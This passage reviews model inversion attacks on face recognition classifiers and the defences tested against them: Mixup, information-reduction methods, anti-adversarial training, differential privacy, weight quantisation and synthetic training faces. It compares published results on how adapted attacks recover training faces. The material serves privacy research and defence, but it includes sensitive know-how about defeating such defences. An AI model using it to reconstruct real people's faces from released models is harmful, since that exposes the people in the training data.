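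An attack starts from random faces, which the model was also not trained on. Zhang and colleagues mapped the confidence of defended models across part of the generator's latent space and found large areas of high confidence far from the target person. The attack entered one of these areas early and made little further progress. Across eight versions of each defence with similar test accuracy, attack accuracy was lower when the model was more confident about faces of people outside its training data, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.96.

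They then changed the confidence directly by dividing the logits by a temperature $T$. If a model gives two people logits of 20 and 10, its confidence in the first is 99.995%. With $T$ at 10, the logits become 2 and 1, and confidence drops to 73%. The ranking stays the same, so test accuracy does too. Raising $T$ from 4 to 35 on defended models lowered average confidence about strangers from 0.90 to 0.37 and raised attack accuracy from 29% to 84%. Making an undefended model more confident lowered attack accuracy from 90% to 56%.

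This counts against the defences, because anyone with the parameters can also divide the logits. It is less clear from the experiment why the attack had failed. PPA's usual loss first divides the logits by the sum of their absolute values, which cancels out the temperature. If Zhang and colleagues used that loss here, as they did in their main tests, the temperature could not have affected the gradients, and the gain must have come from the steps before and after the search, when PPA uses confidence to decide which faces to keep.

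False confidence also explains only part of BiDO's resistance to inversion. An extended version, BiDO+, adds photographs of strangers to the training data. This lowered average confidence about strangers to 0.22, but attack accuracy rose only from 49.40% to 52.39%.

The side effect matters when a system uses a classifier's confidence to reject strangers, as a watchlist might. At a threshold that accepts 95% of photographs of known people, the undefended model wrongly accepted 19% of strangers' photographs, compared with 28% for MIDRE and 98% for negative label smoothing. Most face recognition systems compare embeddings instead, and these tests did not measure how the defences affect those comparisons.

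### The disagreement over Mixup

Zhang and colleagues recommend Mixup for resisting inversion without making the model falsely confident. On FaceScrub, it cut PPA's attack accuracy from 85.93% to 10.93% while lowering test accuracy by only 1.75 points. The model's confidence about strangers fell from 0.42 to 0.27. Mixup had the lowest attack accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset, network and attack. In the eighth, the LoFT method had lower attack accuracy, but its model was about 13 points less accurate.

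Training with softened labels alone gave no protection (86.27%), so the protection must come from blending the photographs. Blending also made each person's photographs less similar to one another in the network's features, and different people's photographs more similar. This could be a drawback for a backbone, which has to distinguish people it was not trained on.

Smith and colleagues' results for Mixup are much worse. Adapting the attack raised its accuracy from 25.6% to 66.8% on CelebA, almost the same as for the undefended model, and from 48.8% to 90.6% on FaceScrub.

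The two groups used the same 152-layer network design, but Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2.5, which blends photographs much more heavily than Smith and colleagues' 0.4. Zhang and colleagues also ran PPA and PPDG, an attack that fine-tunes its generator as it runs, only with the default settings. Heavier blending may explain why even standard PPA did so much worse in their tests on FaceScrub, at 10.93% compared with 48.8%. But the groups also trained their models separately, and standard PPA's results against their undefended CelebA models were very different (73.26% and 45.9%).

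The obvious test is to run Smith and colleagues' adapted attack on models trained with the same code at $\alpha = 2.5$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, and to have people or a multimodal language model judge some of the reconstructions. Heavy blending may well keep some of its advantage. But Zhang and colleagues found that Mixup weakens the gradients an attack receives, and defences that work by obstructing the search have done badly against adaptive attacks. The 10.93% is provisional until someone runs this test.

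### A trade-off with adversarial robustness

MID and BiDO rest on the idea that a model leaks faces because it stores too much information about its training photographs. Torp, Smith and Breuer challenged this in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*. They found that even BiDO, which penalises HSIC, did not lower it at its usual settings. When they changed the settings so that HSIC in the first block of layers fell from 73.7 to 2.2, attack accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.5%.

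They also trained a network on FaceScrub photographs with randomly shuffled names. The network could learn these names only by memorising each photograph, which it did with 99.6% accuracy. PPA failed to produce anything close to the training faces, but this is weaker evidence of resistance to inversion than it looks, because PPA searches for a face that represents a label, and a label attached to random people has no such face. A method designed to find individual training images might still recover the photographs.

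Another experiment deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every training photograph. Attack accuracy was still 59.2%, compared with 63.4% for an undefended model of similar test accuracy, so deleting most of the pixels is a poor defence. But the attack did not necessarily recover the deleted pixels from the model. The remaining 2.2% of a 224 by 224 picture is about 1,100 pixels, about as many as in a complete 33 by 33 picture. That can be enough to recognise someone, and the attacker's generator can fill in the rest.

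Torp and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on adversarial robustness. A model is adversarially robust if small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture do not change its output. Ordinary models also use non-robust features. These patterns help classify real photographs, but people can't see them and tiny changes to the picture can reverse them. A model that relies on these features can recognise a person without encoding much that would help anyone reconstruct the face.

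They tested this on 18 models, either undefended or trained with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI. A formula based on each model's test accuracy and its robustness to three sizes of image change predicted attack accuracy closely, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.952 (1 would be a perfect fit). TL-DMI is the clearest example. On FaceScrub, it cut attack accuracy from 88.2% to 19.0%, but changes of 0.0005 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every test photograph, while the undefended model still classified 89.9% correctly.

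The drawback is smaller in practice than it looks from these figures. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels, so a change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one level and would disappear when the picture was saved. With changes of eight levels, a standard size in robustness tests, the undefended models failed completely too.

Anti-adversarial training tests the explanation by making a model less robust on purpose. Its objective is

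$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\min_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y')\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\delta$ is a tiny change to the photograph, and $y'$ is a randomly chosen wrong person. Given a photograph of Anna, the procedure finds the tiny change that comes closest to making the model classify it as Ben, then trains the model to do exactly that. In an experiment with ten networks, half of them randomly assigned to this training, it reduced attack accuracy from 84% to 6.5%.

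This is good evidence that the training method causes the drop. In Smith and colleagues' tests, it was the only method whose scores stayed low under the adapted attack. It is less clear that the method removes the information. The gradients from these models barely point along the surface of faces that the generator can make, so they may just be guiding the attack poorly. An attacker could try distilling the model into a more robust student and inverting the student. Zhang and colleagues found weaker protection when they trained such models themselves, with attack accuracy of 20.69% on FaceScrub and 56.37% for one CelebA network.

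Torp and colleagues expected the trade-off not to apply to defences that obstruct gradients. Smith and colleagues argue that it does apply, and that it had been missed because the attacks were weak. They fitted the formula to 16 models and used it to predict the results for 32 others, including models trained with negative label smoothing, Trap-MID, RoLSS, MIDRE, Mixup and adversarial training. The pseudo-$R^2$ was 0.598 with the standard attack and evaluator. It rose to 0.740 with the adapted attacks and the adversarially trained evaluator, and the typical error fell from 28 to 16 percentage points.

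An error of 16 points is too large for the formula to replace an actual attack. The formula is also unstable, so the general pattern is more convincing than the exact equation. Test accuracy hardly mattered in the original version but has a large effect in the refitted one, and the effect of robustness to the smallest changes switched from positive to negative.

Mixup could be an exception. For changes of 0.0005 on FaceScrub, Zhang and colleagues calculated that it loses only 0.12 points of robust accuracy for each point of attack accuracy it removes, compared with 1.30 for anti-adversarial training. They left out changes of 0.0025 because the undefended models already did poorly there, but in their tests Mixup reduced robust accuracy at that size to zero on every network. Mixup's apparent advantage would shrink further if heavy blending also turns out to leak more under an adapted attack.

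Adversarial training makes a face recognition model harder to fool with altered pictures, but it may also make the training faces easier to reconstruct. So a developer may have to choose which attack to guard against.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only defence here with a mathematical guarantee against every attack, including attacks that use the parameters. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in one photograph. A training procedure $M$ is differentially private with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

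$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1, adding or removing a photograph can make any outcome of training at most 2.7 times as likely. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how much each photograph can change the parameters in a training step and then adds random noise.

This protects one photograph, but an inversion attack reconstructs a person. The 1,000 people from CelebA in these experiments have about 30 photographs each. Removing them one at a time gives a chain of training sets $D_0,D_1,\dots,D_{30}$, and the inequality applies at every step:

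$$P[M(D_0)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}P[M(D_1)\in S]\le\dots\le e^{30\varepsilon}P[M(D_{30})\in S]$$

An $\varepsilon$ of 1 per photograph therefore guarantees the person only an $\varepsilon$ of 30. That allows an outcome to become about ten trillion times as likely, which is no meaningful protection. DP-SGD's guarantee also includes a term for rare failures, $\delta$, often around one in a million. Across 30 photographs, this term can grow by a factor of about six trillion, so the formal guarantee disappears. These are worst-case limits, and the actual leak may be far smaller.

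A developer can instead treat all of a person's photographs as one unit and limit their combined effect on the model. This guarantee conflicts with the purpose of a classifier meant to recognise known people. Suppose a model trained on 530 people recognises new photographs of person $y$ 95% of the time. If the developer had replaced $y$'s training photographs with someone else's, the model would label $y$ correctly only by chance, about once in 530 tries. The guarantee requires $0.95\le e^{\varepsilon}/530$, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 6.2. An $\varepsilon$ of 1 per person would limit accuracy to about 0.5%.

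This argument does not apply to a backbone released without its classification layer. A backbone is supposed to recognise people who were not in its training data, so it does not need to depend strongly on any one training identity. Useful protection for each person is therefore at least possible, especially with very many training identities.

Wang and Luan note that DP-SGD often reduces accuracy. When Jin and colleagues tested it on a face classifier, accuracy had to fall to 61.7% to bring attack success down to about 21%, while their own defence kept 98.4% accuracy at the same level of attack success. Their attacker saw only labels, which favours their defence because it changes the outputs. An attacker with the parameters could bypass that defence but not DP-SGD's noise, which is added during training. Such an attacker might still use gradients to succeed against the DP-SGD model more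 than 21% of the time.

### Rounding the weights

Quantising a model can block a white-box attack by accident, because it leaves the attack without usable gradients. Liu and Zhu therefore excluded white-box attacks from their main tests.

Information about the input can remain in a model's predictions even when an attack is blocked. No theorem guarantees that rounding a network's weights will make its predictions reveal less, because rounding them changes the whole computation, whereas rounding a fixed list of numbers cannot add information to it. Liu and Zhu proved that if rounding barely changes the predicted probabilities, it can only slightly change how much they reveal about the input. When they measured this information on a palm print model, it changed little at 8 and 6 bits per number. At 4 bits, it fell from 3.77 to 2.66 units when they rounded both weights and signals.

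One study tested face models with RL-MIA, a black-box attack that uses a model's confidence scores to guide its search. An attack counted as successful if both the target model and a separate evaluator assigned the reconstruction to the right person. Rounding a FaceScrub model to 4 bits lowered the success rate slightly, from 57.92% to 53.58%, and lowered the model's accuracy by a similar amount, from 78.98% to 74.40%.

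Liu and Zhu also developed a way to choose the rounding with privacy in mind. It worked well for palm prints, where RL-MIA's success rate fell from 54% to 26% while accuracy fell only from 99.01% to 96.55%. With 50 palms, though, each one changes the success rate by two percentage points. The method helped much less with faces. At an average of 3.5 bits, one version lowered RL-MIA's success rate to 52.26%, while another with almost the same accuracy raised it to 60.38%.

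A white-box attacker could rebuild the network with ordinary arithmetic. They could also keep the rounding when computing the output, but replace the rounding's zero slope with a nonzero approximation when computing gradients. Liu and Zhu use such substitute gradients to adjust their quantised models. Until someone tests this kind of attack, the failure of other attacks on a quantised model is weak evidence of privacy.

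### Training on synthetic or consenting faces

A developer can also avoid the problem by training only on synthetic identities, so that a successful inversion attack reconstructs someone who does not exist. This protection holds whatever method the attacker uses, even if the developer releases the classification layer and training checkpoints.

But the generator that made the synthetic faces learned from real photographs. If it reproduced some of those people closely, their faces could reach the recognition model through the synthetic data. Borsukiewicz and colleagues did no better than guessing when they tried to identify the real photographs behind a model's synthetic data, which is mildly reassuring, although they tested whole datasets and not individual people. The developer also has to keep the training data synthetic, because fine-tuning the model on customers' photographs would bring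 the original risk back for those customers.

Synthetic faces may also make the model less accurate, especially on profiles, as they did for the student network in *SynthDistill*. The developer can avoid this loss by using photographs of consenting participants, if it can recruit enough of them. Consent does not make the model harder to invert, so the developer should tell participants that someone with the parameters may be able to reconstruct their faces. If a participant later withdraws, deleting their photographs does not remove the effect on the weights. The developer would have to retrain the model without those photographs, and could not recall copies that others had already downloaded.
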